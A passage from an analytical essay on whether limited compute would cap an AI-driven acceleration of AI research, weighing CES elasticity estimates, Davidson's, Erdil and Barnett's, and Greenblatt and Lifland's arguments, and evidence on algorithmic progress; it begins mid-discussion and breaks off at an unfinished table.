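which is the law itself, with α as the share of the work that can't go faster. A ρ between −1 and 0 describes a more adaptable process, in which researchers with plenty of labour and little compute rearrange their work to rely more on labour. So the formula can allow for Kokotajlo and Lifland's point that AIs needn't do the same research as before, and there can still be a ceiling.

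The table gives the ceilings for α = 0.5, the value Davidson uses throughout. It also gives the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is how economists usually report their estimates.

| ρ | σ | Fastest possible progress with today's compute |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (Amdahl's law) | 0.50 | 2 times today's pace |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 times |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 102 times |
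| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1 | No ceiling |

Small differences in ρ matter a lot because halving it squares the ceiling. With α at 0.5, labour alone could produce a multiplier of 250 only if ρ were closer to zero than about −0.13, and a multiplier of 2,000 only if ρ were closer than about −0.09. Few statistical studies could distinguish those values from zero.

### The figure borrowed from factories

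Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made the best-known version of the argument shortly before *AI 2027* came out, in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). Earlier work at Epoch had concluded that if researchers' effort were the only input to research, a software intelligence explosion would be about as likely as not. Erdil and Barnett think that assumption is probably false, because research also needs data from experiments. If the two inputs are complements, an explosion can last only until the company runs short of compute for experiments.

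Erdil and Barnett say they know of no good estimate of how complementary compute and labour are in AI research, so they borrow one from manufacturing. *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2014) estimated how easily American manufacturers replace workers with machinery. It used data on individual plants, counting both changes in each plant's methods and shifts of production between plants. For manufacturing as a whole, it found a σ of about 0.7, which means that if labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to machinery, manufacturers raise their ratio of machinery to labour by about 0.7%. According to Erdil and Barnett, a σ of 0.7 is low enough to make any software-only explosion "fizzle out after less than an order of magnitude of improvement in efficiency".

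They don't show how they get from 0.7 to a factor of ten. Davidson reconstructs the argument by converting 0.7 to a ρ of about −0.4, which gives a ceiling of 6 when α is 0.5. (Without the rounding, ρ is −0.43 and the ceiling is 5.) But he isn't sure that this is what they had in mind. His 6 is a limit on the speed of progress, whereas their factor of ten is a limit on how far software improves before the acceleration fades. A company limited to six times today's pace could still improve its software a thousandfold, given enough time.

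The argument probably also depends on ideas getting harder to find. In a software intelligence explosion, better software lets the company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and they improve the software further. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the outcome depends on the returns to research effort, or *r*. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, because the growing workforce more than makes up for the harder problems, and fades if *r* is below 1. They cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research, which assume that nothing else limits progress.

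Fixed compute limits the speedup because only one of the two inputs, labour, is growing. In the CES formula, *r* is then multiplied by labour's share of the total, which starts at a half when α is 0.5. That reduces the range of 1.2 to 1.9 to between 0.6 and 0.95, which is below 1, so the loop slows down from the start. Kokotajlo and Lifland put *r* much higher, at about 4, which halves to 2, so progress accelerates at first. But labour's share shrinks as labour grows, and with a σ of 0.7 the product falls below 1 once labour has grown about 13-fold. This is only one way to reconstruct the claim, but the result is near an order of magnitude.

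Kokotajlo and Lifland also rely on their higher *r* in their reply to Erdil and Barnett. Most estimates of *r* measure how much less compute a new method needs to match an old result. Kokotajlo and Lifland give more weight to abilities that the old methods might never have reached with any amount of compute. They agree that the need for experiments lowers *r*, but expect it to stay well above 1. A higher *r* would prolong the acceleration but wouldn't raise the ceiling on speed, which depends only on α and ρ, so their reply is incomplete for anyone who accepts a ρ of −0.4.

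There are good reasons not to accept this argument yet. A factory is a doubtful guide to a research laboratory, as Davidson argues, and even the estimate for factories has changed. In the version of their paper published seven years later, Oberfield and Raval (2021) put σ between 0.5 and 0.7. Taken literally, the new estimate supports Erdil and Barnett, since it lowers the ceiling from about 5 to between 2 and 5. Other economic estimates that Davidson mentions put ρ between −1.2 and −0.15, which gives ceilings from about 2 to about 100. A ceiling of 100 would allow the forecast's speedup of 25, but not 250.

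Erdil and Barnett offer two other, weaker pieces of evidence. Among the areas of software they have studied, AI has had the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, both roughly three to four times a year. They take this as a sign that experiments matter, but admit it can't show whether labour could replace them. They also point out that programming libraries, AI coding tools and better laboratory equipment have already automated a good deal of research without causing an explosion. This could mean that research tasks are complements, or simply that the automation was too limited. They conclude that such an explosion is unlikely by default, but allow that AI research might be an unusual case with a σ of 1 or more.

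There is still no settled estimate of how much compute limits AI research. Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), used data from AI companies, and two versions of their model gave opposite answers about whether compute would be a bottleneck. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call those findings inconclusive, and Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on compute bottlenecks as mixed.

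### What the forecast's own survey figure implies

The ceilings in the table also depend on setting α to 0.5, a convenient assumption. The forecast's adjusted survey answer, that research would go at 40% of its current pace with a tenth of the compute, can replace this assumption. The calculation below is an illustration and does not come from Kokotajlo and Lifland or from Erdil and Barnett.

Setting *K* to 0.1, *L* to 1 and *Y* to 0.4 in the CES formula gives

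α = (0.4^ρ − 1) ÷ (0.1^ρ − 1)

so each value of ρ has its own matching α. For ρ = −0.2, for example, α is about 0.34. Every row of the next table therefore agrees with the survey figure, and the rows differ only in how well labour can replace compute.

| ρ | Matching α | Pace with 30 times the labour | Pace with 900 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 7.8 | 60 | None |
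| −0.2 | 0.34 | 7.1 | 28 | 208 |
| −0.4 | 0.29 | 6.5 | 15 | 22 |
| −1 | 0.17 | 5.1 | 6.0 | 6 |

With 30 times the labour, the choice of ρ hardly matters. Even Amdahl's law gives a speedup of 5, compared with nearly 8 with no ceiling. This step amounts to a cut to a thirtieth of the compute, which isn't far from the cut to a tenth that the survey asked about. All the curves pass through the survey's answer, so they are still close together just beyond it. A critic who thinks ρ is −0.4 can accept the speedup of 7 that Kokotajlo and Lifland give for this step.

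The curves give different results once the forecast adds 30 times as many copies, bringing the total labour to 900 times the original. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that the extra copies would triple the pace, bringing the speedup to 21. With a ρ of 0, the extra copies would multiply the pace by nearly 8. Their guess is about what the CES formula gives when ρ is −0.3, which puts the ceiling at about 46. So their numbers for this part of the calculation look more like a curve that levels off than a power law. They may not have meant to imply a ceiling. Extra workers in parallel are less useful than faster ones even when compute is plentiful, and if that is the main reason they guessed only a tripling, ρ could be closer to zero.

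The polls' answers about having ten times the compute also hint at the value of ρ. With α fitted to the 40% figure, ten times the compute should make research about 2 times faster if ρ is −0.2, 1.6 times faster if it is −0.4 and 1.18 times faster if it is −1. The Slack median was 1.18, which matches a ρ of −1, the value that gives Amdahl's law. The Twitter median was towards the high end of the range from 1.2 to 2, which suggests a ρ between roughly −0.2 and −0.4.

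This estimate deserves little weight because it depends on which answers are combined. If the unadjusted 60% replaces the 40%, the Slack median gives a ρ of about −0.6 and a ceiling near 38, while the Twitter median gives a ρ of about zero and so no ceiling. Better answers would be easy to get. Cunningham and colleagues propose asking managers at AI companies how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

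If the ceiling is 208, the forecast's speedup of 25 is well below it, but 250 is above it and 2,000 is almost ten times too high. If the ceiling is 22, even 25 is slightly too high for labour alone, though part of the forecast's 25 comes from making every researcher as good as the best. The superhuman coder's speedup of 5 is below every ceiling in the table. The dispute over ρ therefore matters little for the start of the takeoff but a great deal for its last two stages.

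However, that is true only if better research counts as more labour. Kokotajlo and Lifland treat better research as making each experiment worth more, which multiplies *K* instead of *L* in the formula and raises the ceiling in proportion. With a ceiling of 22, a multiplier of 250 would require each experiment to be worth at least 12 times as much as today's, and a multiplier of 2,000 would require at least 93 times as much. With a ceiling of 208, a multiplier of 250 would require only 1.2 times as much, and a multiplier of 2,000 about 10 times.

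For comparison, in the forecast the superintelligent AI researcher chooses experiments about ten times as well as the SAR. Greenblatt guessed that much better taste and flawless execution could make a fixed amount of experiment compute more than 100 times as useful, which would be enough for a speedup of 2,000 even with Erdil and Barnett's figure from manufacturing. He reached this figure by assuming that the best employee of an AI company uses compute about ten times as well as the median one, and that the same pattern continues well beyond the best human.

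## Replies that AI research is less bound by compute than factories are by machines

The low ceilings in the compute objection come from a ρ that economists measured in factories. In an April 2025 research note for Forethought, Tom Davidson gave seven reasons to expect a ρ closer to zero in AI research, which would raise the ceiling or remove it. Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland used a thought experiment instead of the formula. They argued that if slowing a company's researchers down would cripple it, speeding them up should help it a great deal.

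### What the economists measured

Davidson first questions the quality of the economic estimates. Studies of ρ have trouble separating causation from correlation, and in many of them the ratio of labour to capital varies by only about a factor of two. In the AI 2027 forecast, research labour grows 900-fold on the way to the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), while compute stays fixed. Applying a factory estimate to that forecast therefore means extrapolating far beyond the data. Economists use the CES formula largely because it is mathematically convenient, and as far as Davidson knows, nobody has tested it over so wide a range.

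That is a good reason to distrust a ceiling of 6, but it doesn't favour a higher ρ over a lower one. It applies equally to the forecast's power law, which Kokotajlo and Lifland extended from a single poll answer.

Davidson's point about time does favour a higher ρ. Most studies measure how output changes within a year or so of a change in labour, and studies of longer periods tend to find values nearer zero. Over the very long run, the Cobb-Douglas function, in which ρ is exactly zero, describes the growth of whole economies well. The economist Chad Jones suggested in 2003 that a firm that suddenly gets many more workers can't do much with them on its existing machines, but that over the years firms invent ways of producing that suit the new mix of workers and machines. Davidson expects a sudden influx of AI researchers to adjust in the same way, but much faster. They would be short of compute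 at first, then reorganise research to make better use of abundant thinking. Because they think so quickly, this might take days or weeks.

There are two problems with applying this to AI research. First, the long-run data come from economies that kept adding machines as they grew, so they don't show what happens when the stock of machines is fixed. Second, someone has to invent Jones's new methods. For an AI company, that is itself research, and it takes experiments to find out whether a method works, so fast thinking shortens only part of the process.

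Davidson also uses a toy example, which he credits to Greenblatt, to show that labour can in principle fully replace compute. Given enough AIs, some of them could work through a neural network's arithmetic in their own reasoning, and so simulate an experiment without any experiment compute. Davidson says this wouldn't be feasible in practice. The AIs run on chips too, and simulating an experiment this way would use far more chips than running it.

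Davidson's next reason is that economists' estimates cover adding workers, but not making the same workers much cleverer or having them think 30 times faster, which is most of what happens in AI 2027. He expects compute to limit those gains less than it limits gains from adding workers. His evidence on ability is the forecast's poll of eight researchers, but they were comparing people who work with today's supply of chips. He has no comparable evidence for thinking speed.

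He also argues that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a company with fixed compute can keep running more of them. How much this helps depends on whether small experiments can replace large ones.

### Is a low ceiling believable?

The sixth of Davidson's seven reasons, which he lists roughly from least to most important, concerns the maximum possible speedup. He finds it implausible that a company given trillions of the most capable AI researchers possible today would progress less than 10 times as fast as it does now, and "kinda implausible" that it would progress less than 30 times as fast. This counts against nearly all the economic estimates of ρ. He reached this view by thinking about what such a workforce could do and discussing it with AI researchers. The workforce could run smaller, better-designed experiments and stop them early, optimise every layer of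 software, and think of much better algorithms. A washing-machine factory has no real equivalent of running a smaller experiment, and it would gain much less from optimising every part of its process.

The contrast with the factory supports a higher ρ, but the figures of 10 and 30 are intuitions about the quantity in dispute. Researchers may find it easier to judge a maximum speed than ρ, so their estimates have some value, but the people Davidson consulted were guessing about a workforce that nobody has seen. He acknowledges that a sceptic could accept that the maximum speed is low, and he thinks that position is worth exploring.

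Davidson's last argument is that a company needs only one route to superintelligence. He suggests considering the most promising route, whereas the CES formula makes research depend on its most limiting input. Perhaps researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, get very far with better scaffolding around existing models, or use each model's output to train the next. Each route would have its own ρ, and the company would move its effort to whichever made the best use of abundant labour.

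If one route supplied a tenth of today's progress and needed almost no compute, AIs that made it 1,000 times faster would raise total progress to 100 times today's pace, even if every other route stood still. Amdahl's law wouldn't apply, because the company wouldn't have to finish the slow parts. But the route would have to keep yielding improvements. Researchers working on scaffolding, for example, would get through in one year what would take a thousand years at today's pace, and scaffolding would probably stop helping long before they had done that much work. Davidson names plausible routes but has no measurements of how much progress any of them could yield.

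The narrow range of the data is solid evidence against relying on factory estimates. The long-run studies support a higher ρ in economies, but it is doubtful that they apply to AI research. The argument about ceilings is mostly intuition, and it influences his final number the most.

### Between −0.2 and 0

Davidson concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. The lower end follows from his view of the ceiling, since a ρ of −0.2 limits progress to about 30 times today's pace. An earlier Forethought report assumed a ρ of 0, which he now considers a little too high.

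He also argues that differences within this range hardly matter until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. If so, compute wouldn't hold back the early stages of a software intelligence explosion. The CES formula, with his α of 0.5 and compute fixed, gives the following speedups.

| Labour, compared with today | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.1 | ρ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 100 times | 10 | 7.7 | 6.0 |
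| 1,000 times | 32 | 18 | 10 |
| 100,000 times | 316 | 66 | 20 |

He is right for 10 or even 100 times the labour. With 1,000 times the labour, the two ends of his range differ by a factor of three, which is a large difference for AI 2027. The SAR's 900-fold increase in labour would give a speedup of 30 if ρ is 0 but only about 10 if ρ is −0.2. In the second case, reaching the forecast's 25 through labour alone would take about three million times today's labour. Better researchers could make up some of the difference, and so could a smaller weight on compute. With the α that matches the forecast's adjusted survey answer, a ρ of −0.2 gives a speedup of 28.

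Davidson estimated a 10 to 40% chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks. He defined this as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year, without new hardware. Effective training compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, so a method that needs half as much compute for the same result doubles effective training compute. He called the numbers very tentative and wasn't sure he really disagreed with Erdil and Barnett about the outcome.

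AI 2027 forecasts faster progress than the event to which Davidson gave at most a 40% chance. Davidson and Houlden (2025) write in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that effective compute has lately grown about tenfold a year. At that rate, five orders of magnitude correspond to about five years of progress. By their rough conversion, AI 2027's median forecast has AI making six years of progress in the eight months between the superhuman coder and the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR). In their simulations, an explosion faster than that median has a probability of about 20%.

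Davidson and Houlden set ρ to 0 in those simulations and call this an important assumption. They allow for scarce compute mainly in the initial speedup, which they estimate for a company that replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times faster. In their simplest calculation, progress rises with the square root of labour, so thinking 30 times faster makes progress 5.5 times faster. Having 30 times as many workers adds a factor of only 2.8, because parallel workers duplicate effort and get in each other's way, and the combined speedup is 15. Their survey-based estimates ranged from 10 to 28.

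They chose a median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because weaker AIs would already have found many of the easiest improvements. This is a cautious start, but the model has no compute ceiling on later progress, which slows only when improvements become too hard to find. A critic who assumes a ρ of −0.2 could accept the initial 8 and still reject much of the acceleration after it.

### Three imaginary companies

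Greenblatt, the main author, and Lifland give an argument that doesn't require an estimate of ρ. Their 2025 post on the AI Futures Project's blog, *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, compares three companies with the same total compute, equal to 10 million H100 chips running for a year.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
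| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Ability | The median at a leading AI company | The usual mix at a leading company that has hired rapidly | The 100 best in the world |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Chips per researcher | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

NormalCorp is a leading AI company a few years from now. AutomatedCorp is the same company after AI has taken over its research, with 200,000 copies of an AI that matches the best humans and thinks 50 times faster. Such an AI does 50 years of thinking in a calendar year, so the table lists AutomatedCorp with 50 years and a fiftieth of the chips. SlowCorp is the opposite case, with researchers who are slower, fewer and less able than NormalCorp's.

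The argument then goes as follows:

1. SlowCorp would achieve much less than NormalCorp. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's entire output in at most a tenth of its year.
2. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp. Researchers again get 50 times as long to work and become more able, and their number rises 50-fold instead of fivefold.
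3. Nothing suggests that the returns to more, faster and better labour drop off just at the level of today's researchers.
4. So AutomatedCorp should make progress at least about 10 times faster than NormalCorp. Greenblatt's best guess is 20 times.

Conversely, someone who thinks SlowCorp would do nearly as well as NormalCorp should expect little from automating research. Few people would say that about SlowCorp, so a sceptic has to explain why automating research would speed up progress so much less than SlowCorp's disadvantages would slow it.

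Greenblatt's guess of 20 is close to the forecast's 25 for the SAR, and he chose the number and speed of AutomatedCorp's researchers to resemble the SAR's. The argument does not directly support the forecast's 250 or 2,000, because AutomatedCorp's researchers are no better than the best humans. Greenblatt also assumes that the AIs have overcome their lack of diversity. Kokotajlo and Lifland halved their own estimate to account for this lack, and halving Greenblatt's would reduce it from 20 to 10.

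### How the step up might differ from the step down

Greenblatt and Lifland look for reasons why the two steps might not match. One is the parallelization penalty, the loss from adding researchers who work in parallel instead of making each one faster. The penalty probably grows with the size of the workforce, so they deliberately increased AutomatedCorp's staff 50-fold, compared with 5-fold in the other step. If progress rises with the number of workers to the power 0.7 in a small company, going from 800 to 4,000 people multiplies it by 5^0.7, or 3.1. If the power falls to 0.3 in a large company, going from 4,000 to 200,000 has about the same effect, multiplying progress by 50^0.3, or 3.2.

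One reader who commented on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* still thought a 10-fold speedup more likely than a 20-fold one, because a thousand research groups working in parallel might find the same 20 insights 50 times over, and the difficulty of managing them might grow faster than their number. Greenblatt replied that most of AutomatedCorp's advantage is in speed. Even if the number of workers is raised to the power of 0.4, which he called about the harshest parallelization penalty he had heard of, having 50 times the workers is equivalent to a fivefold increase in speed, and the AIs also think 50 times faster. The thought experiment uses an even harsher penalty, 0.3, so the argument doesn't seem to fail because of parallelization.

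A better objection is that people need time to get into a problem, and a company with only a week would lose much of it to getting organised. SlowCorp might therefore achieve less than a fiftieth of a year's work, for reasons that wouldn't give AutomatedCorp a matching gain. Greenblatt suggests giving SlowCorp two weeks to compensate. He says 50 uninterrupted years might be worth more than 50 separate ones, but he expects cutting a year to a week to hurt more than extending it to 50 years would help.

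The changes in researchers' ability don't match either. SlowCorp loses its best people, while AutomatedCorp keeps its best and brings everyone else up to their level. If a handful of excellent researchers make most of the important decisions, losing them would hurt much more than having thousands more would help. A closer match would make every SlowCorp researcher worse, and every AutomatedCorp researcher better, by the gap between the median and the best. Greenblatt avoided that version because readers would have had to imagine researchers far outside the human range.

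Another commenter objected that SlowCorp's staff, with 625,000 chips per researcher, would hardly know what to do with them. AI companies have built their methods around the present ratio of labour to compute, so a company dropped into such a different situation would "flounder and die immediately". The commenter argued that if researchers had always been slow and chips plentiful, companies would have automated the search for good settings long ago and designed big training runs to finish in a day. A SlowCorp that had developed in those conditions would do much better than the one in the thought experiment, but the commenter couldn't imagine its world well enough to say how much better.

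This objection weakens the argument's starting intuition, but it doesn't clearly imply a smaller speedup, because AutomatedCorp has 50 years to adapt its methods, as the commenter acknowledged. The two SlowCorps differ in the same way as Jones's short run and long run. People imagining SlowCorp picture a company that hasn't adapted, while Greenblatt and Lifland want to know about one that has.

A third commenter said that automation gives a company more researchers, who can think for longer between experiments, but suspected that the returns to thinking longer fall quickly. Pooling the judgement of many researchers might not help much either, since researchers acquire most of their taste by seeing how experiments turn out. This matters less for the SAR, which already has the taste of the best human, but it matters a great deal for the later milestones, where the AIs have to develop better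 taste than any human from a limited supply of experiments.

### Wheat, water and the balance of inputs

In Greenblatt and Lifland's most important test, a farmer who grows wheat with a hundredth of the usual water harvests much less, but a hundred times the usual water hardly increases the harvest. A company may resemble a farm with the right amount of water if it has hired researchers and bought chips until another dollar spent on either is equally useful. Taking labour away would then slow its research a lot, while adding labour would speed it up only a little.

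The CES formula shows how much this could matter. With Greenblatt's parallelization penalties applied and differences in ability left out, SlowCorp has about 155 times less effective labour than NormalCorp, and AutomatedCorp has about 155 times more. The next table gives an illustrative calculation that isn't in the post, with α set to 0.5 so that the inputs are in balance at NormalCorp.

| ρ | NormalCorp's progress compared with SlowCorp's | AutomatedCorp's progress compared with NormalCorp's |
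|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 times | 12 times |
| −0.2 | 23 times | 7 times |
| −0.4 | 37 times | 4 times |
| −1 | 78 times | 2 times |

Every row satisfies Greenblatt's first premise, that SlowCorp would be at least ten times worse off, but the argument's conclusion holds only in the top row. The two columns always multiply to 155, so when the inputs are in balance, the worse off SlowCorp is, the less automation helps. A sceptic can therefore agree that SlowCorp would do very badly and still expect a small speedup. The dispute depends instead on the third premise, that today's companies aren't in a special position where labour has just stopped being scarce.

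Greenblatt had two reasons for doubting that AI research is as bound by compute as factories are by machines. First, companies can't balance labour and compute simply by spending more on labour, because no salary will buy a researcher who thinks 50 times faster. Second, the supply of compute has changed enormously without research ever seeming to run out of uses for labour or compute. Greenblatt estimated that research in 2025 used over 10 million times as much compute as at the time of AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the modern boom in AI.

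He had made the same criticism of the CES argument in a comment on Davidson's note. He argued that to get a ceiling of 6, Davidson and Erdil and Barnett have to assume that compute and labour are about equally valuable at today's levels. That would be "an astonishing coincidence", because compute has been growing so much faster than labour.

Greenblatt illustrated this with a world that has as much compute as ours but only one AI researcher, Bob, who is no better than a company's median employee and thinks ten times more slowly. Bob could use the same formula, with the same ρ of −0.4, to conclude that billions of superintelligences would make AI progress only about four times faster. Yet today's human researchers clearly make far more than four times Bob's progress. By the same reasoning, a company with today's staff and only an abacus could wrongly conclude that modern chips would be of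 little use.

The ceiling depends heavily on the starting balance between compute and labour. With ρ at −0.2, the ceiling is 32 if the two have equal weight. It rises to about 410 if labour is scarcer today and compute's weight is 0.3, and falls to 6 if compute is scarcer and its weight is 0.7.

Greenblatt's historical evidence is stronger than his thought experiments. In the comment he estimated that since AlexNet, experiment compute had grown by about eight orders of magnitude and the number of people working on frontier AI by three or perhaps four. Allowing for parallelization, he thought labour had grown by only about two. If the two inputs were poor substitutes, such uneven growth should have made one of them nearly useless. With eight orders of magnitude for compute, three for labour and a ρ of −0.4, a 1% increase in labour in 2012 would have raised the pace of progress by only about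 0.01% if the inputs are in balance today. If they were in balance in 2012, extra compute would add almost nothing today. Neither seems true. With a ρ of −0.2, the imbalance is only about ten to one.

He added that if ρ were well below zero, companies would be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as chips get cheaper, and he thought they plainly were not.

Davidson accepted the historical argument as an objection to the simple model in his note, and said it moved him further towards a ρ above −0.2. But he denied being confused about the starting point. He argued that both inputs must be quite valuable at the margin, because top researchers earn very high salaries and researchers keep asking for more compute. Neither Bob's company nor the company with an abacus could justify starting from an α of 0.5, because the first would notice it had no use for more chips and the second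 that it had no use for more researchers.

I find Davidson's answer partly convincing. Companies' demand for both inputs is evidence that neither is useless today, but it is much weaker evidence that their weights are equal. High salaries and impatient researchers would be just as consistent with an α of 0.3 or 0.7. Another commenter questioned how much the salaries show, since a famous researcher may be worth a lot to a company for impressing investors.

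Davidson suggested another explanation for the history, which is that the scarce input might be near-frontier experiments, those whose size is a substantial fraction of the largest training run of the day. Companies have enlarged their biggest runs about as fast as their total compute, so the number of such experiments they can run hasn't grown by orders of magnitude. On that view, the growth since AlexNet is weak evidence about ρ, and companies have to keep spending more on compute just to run the same number of these experiments. Another commenter pointed out that compute has become much cheaper while wages have risen. Companies would have bought more compute per researcher under almost any ρ, so estimating ρ requires comparing the change in purchases with the change in prices.

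Greenblatt also argues for symmetry by imagining aliens who have our compute but whose researchers think 50 times more slowly than ours and are only as good as our median researcher. If the aliens went through the same thought experiment, their NormalCorp would be our SlowCorp. They would be wrong to conclude that automation would barely help, because our own companies show how much faster research can go. Greenblatt argues that we should expect a similar gain unless we have a specific reason to think our position differs from the aliens'.

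Davidson replied that we may have such a reason. Slow aliens wouldn't have time to write code for the experiments that their chips could run, so they wouldn't ask for more chips, whereas our researchers do. But he doubted his own reply. The aliens could still use extra compute for automated searches over model designs, or to run every experiment at full scale. Evolution produced intelligence by trying things on a vast scale with almost no thought. He said the aliens were probably the best argument against a ceiling set by near-frontier experiments, although a determined defender of that ceiling could insist that more compute would be useless to the aliens.

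Greenblatt and Davidson also discussed how the ceiling on the speedup could be low without a coincidence. Greenblatt suggested a model in which extra compute always helps, but the gain from adding labour levels off at some maximum however much compute there is. This could happen if researchers eventually can't improve an experiment's design, and replacing it with many small ones would only make things worse. He found the model "somewhat plausible", although it implies that if compute and labour grew together for long enough, adding labour would eventually stop helping. Davidson found that implication less strange than Greenblatt did, but neither expected the effect to limit the speedup to less than a factor of 10.

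Davidson considered whether the limit might be how many experiments a company can run one after another in a day. Progress would then rise almost in proportion to research effort at first and level off steeply later. He rejected this because the same reasoning implies that other sciences should have reached a size beyond which more research was pointless, and none has. He also noted that progress would start to level off just above the human level only if the constants were chosen carefully. Greenblatt raised the same objection about coincidence, and it applies to any model with a low ceiling.

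These exchanges make a speedup of 10 or 20 from SAR-level AI easier to believe, but they don't measure it. Greenblatt expects a slower takeoff than AI 2027 describes. In *Ryan Greenblatt*, a 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, he gave a median of four or five years of AI progress in the year after AIs match the top human experts at AI research. Davidson and Houlden convert the AI 2027 forecast to about ten years of progress in 13 months. Greenblatt agreed in the interview that compute is "just really helpful" for research, and that near-frontier experiments have historically driven much of it. He expected decisions about very large experiments to be the hardest part of the work for AIs to learn, because a company gets only a few tries at each.

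## Whether small experiments can stand in for large ones

Davidson's note for Forethought argued that better algorithms let a company run more experiments with the same compute. If algorithms become twice as efficient, training a model of a given ability takes half the compute, so the company can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. Both inputs to research then grow as software improves.

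A sceptic can reply that experiments on last year's models may teach little about building next year's. On this view, researchers need near-frontier experiments, and better algorithms don't let a company run more of them.

### Two ways of counting experiments

Suppose a company's largest training run takes 10^27 arithmetic operations, and the company can use the same number of operations for experiments each year. If a near-frontier experiment takes 1% as many operations as the largest run, or 10^25, the company can run 100 of them a year. Model A is the model that 10^25 operations would train today.

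| Efficiency of algorithms | Operations needed to train Model A | Possible experiments on Model A per year | Possible near-frontier experiments per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 10^25 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 times today's | 5 × 10^24 | 200 | 100 |
| 10 times | 10^24 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 100 times | 10^23 | 10,000 | 100 |

If experiments on Model A stay useful, the ceiling rises as algorithms become more efficient. Algorithms that are ten times as efficient allow ten times as many experiments on the same compute. In the CES formula, this raises the ceiling tenfold, from the 6 that Davidson derived from factory data to 60. If only near-frontier experiments count, as in one version of Whitfill and Wu's statistical model, the ceiling stays at 6.

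Davidson gives two reasons for doubting that near-frontier experiments are the bottleneck. First, researchers might not need them if they can extrapolate from runs that use ever smaller fractions of the company's compute. Second, over the past ten years the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's total supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments. Davidson argues that algorithmic progress would have slowed if these experiments had been the bottleneck, and it doesn't seem to have.

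### Did the progress come from scale itself?

The historical argument is weaker for a single company than for the world. Davidson himself pointed out to Greenblatt that the number of near-frontier experiments each leading company can run has stayed roughly constant. AI 2027 is about one company, and the sceptic would expect steady progress alongside a constant number of experiments.

Measured progress has held up. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analysed 230 language models and found no clear slowdown after the arrival of the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before.

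Measured algorithmic progress can continue without new discoveries. It is usually measured by how much less compute a newer model needs to match an older one, and some algorithms save a larger share of compute in larger training runs. A company that finds one of these algorithms and keeps enlarging its training runs will appear to make algorithmic progress every year.

This is hard to rule out because compute and capabilities rose together. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) note that training compute and the length of the tasks AI can complete both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. They model algorithmic progress as a by-product of investment in compute, which rules out an explosion driven by software alone. The steady growth is compatible with their model, but also with Davidson's view.

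In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, no more than leading models used in 2025. Larger training runs therefore can't explain most of that growth.

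That only partly supports Davidson. If a company's training runs stay the same size while its total compute grows, it can run more near-frontier experiments than before, so fast progress in those conditions is not evidence that such experiments are unimportant.

### Josephson's two kinds of advance

A month after AI 2027 came out, Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, wrote a guest post for Epoch AI, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), about whether the takeoff in AI 2027 was possible. He argues that the answer depends on whether the benefits of the most important algorithmic advances appear in small models. His evidence comes from *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025), a preprint he wrote with four colleagues.

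The paper calls an advance compute-independent if it gives similar gains at low and high levels of compute, and compute-dependent if it gives large gains at high compute but little benefit, or even harm, at low compute. It sorts seven well-known advances into these two groups, mainly from a reading of the literature, and uses the original papers to estimate how much each one reduces the compute needed to reach the same performance.

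| Advance | What it does | Kind | Gain in training efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Processes all the words of a text at once instead of in sequence | Dependent | 20 to 50 times |
| Mixture of experts | Uses only part of the network for each word | Dependent | 7 to 11 times |
| Sparse attention | Relates each word to only some of the earlier ones | Dependent | 4.8 to 7 times |
| Multi-query attention | Saves memory when the model generates text | Dependent | None, but generates text 12 times faster |
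| Rotary position embeddings | Encodes the order of words better | Independent | 1.7 times |
| Layer normalization | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range | Independent | 1.67 times |
| FlashAttention | Arranges the calculation to suit the chip's memory | Independent | None, but runs 2 to 4 times faster |

Josephson attributes perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain to the compute-dependent advances. Because these gains multiply, comparing them on a logarithmic scale is fairer. On that scale, the compute-dependent share is still about 88%, using the middle of the preprint's ranges.

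The team also experimented on two small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They trained each variant for 50,000 steps and compared how quickly the variants reached a given accuracy in predicting text. A gain below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

| Change | Gain with 50 million parameters | Gain with 110 million parameters |
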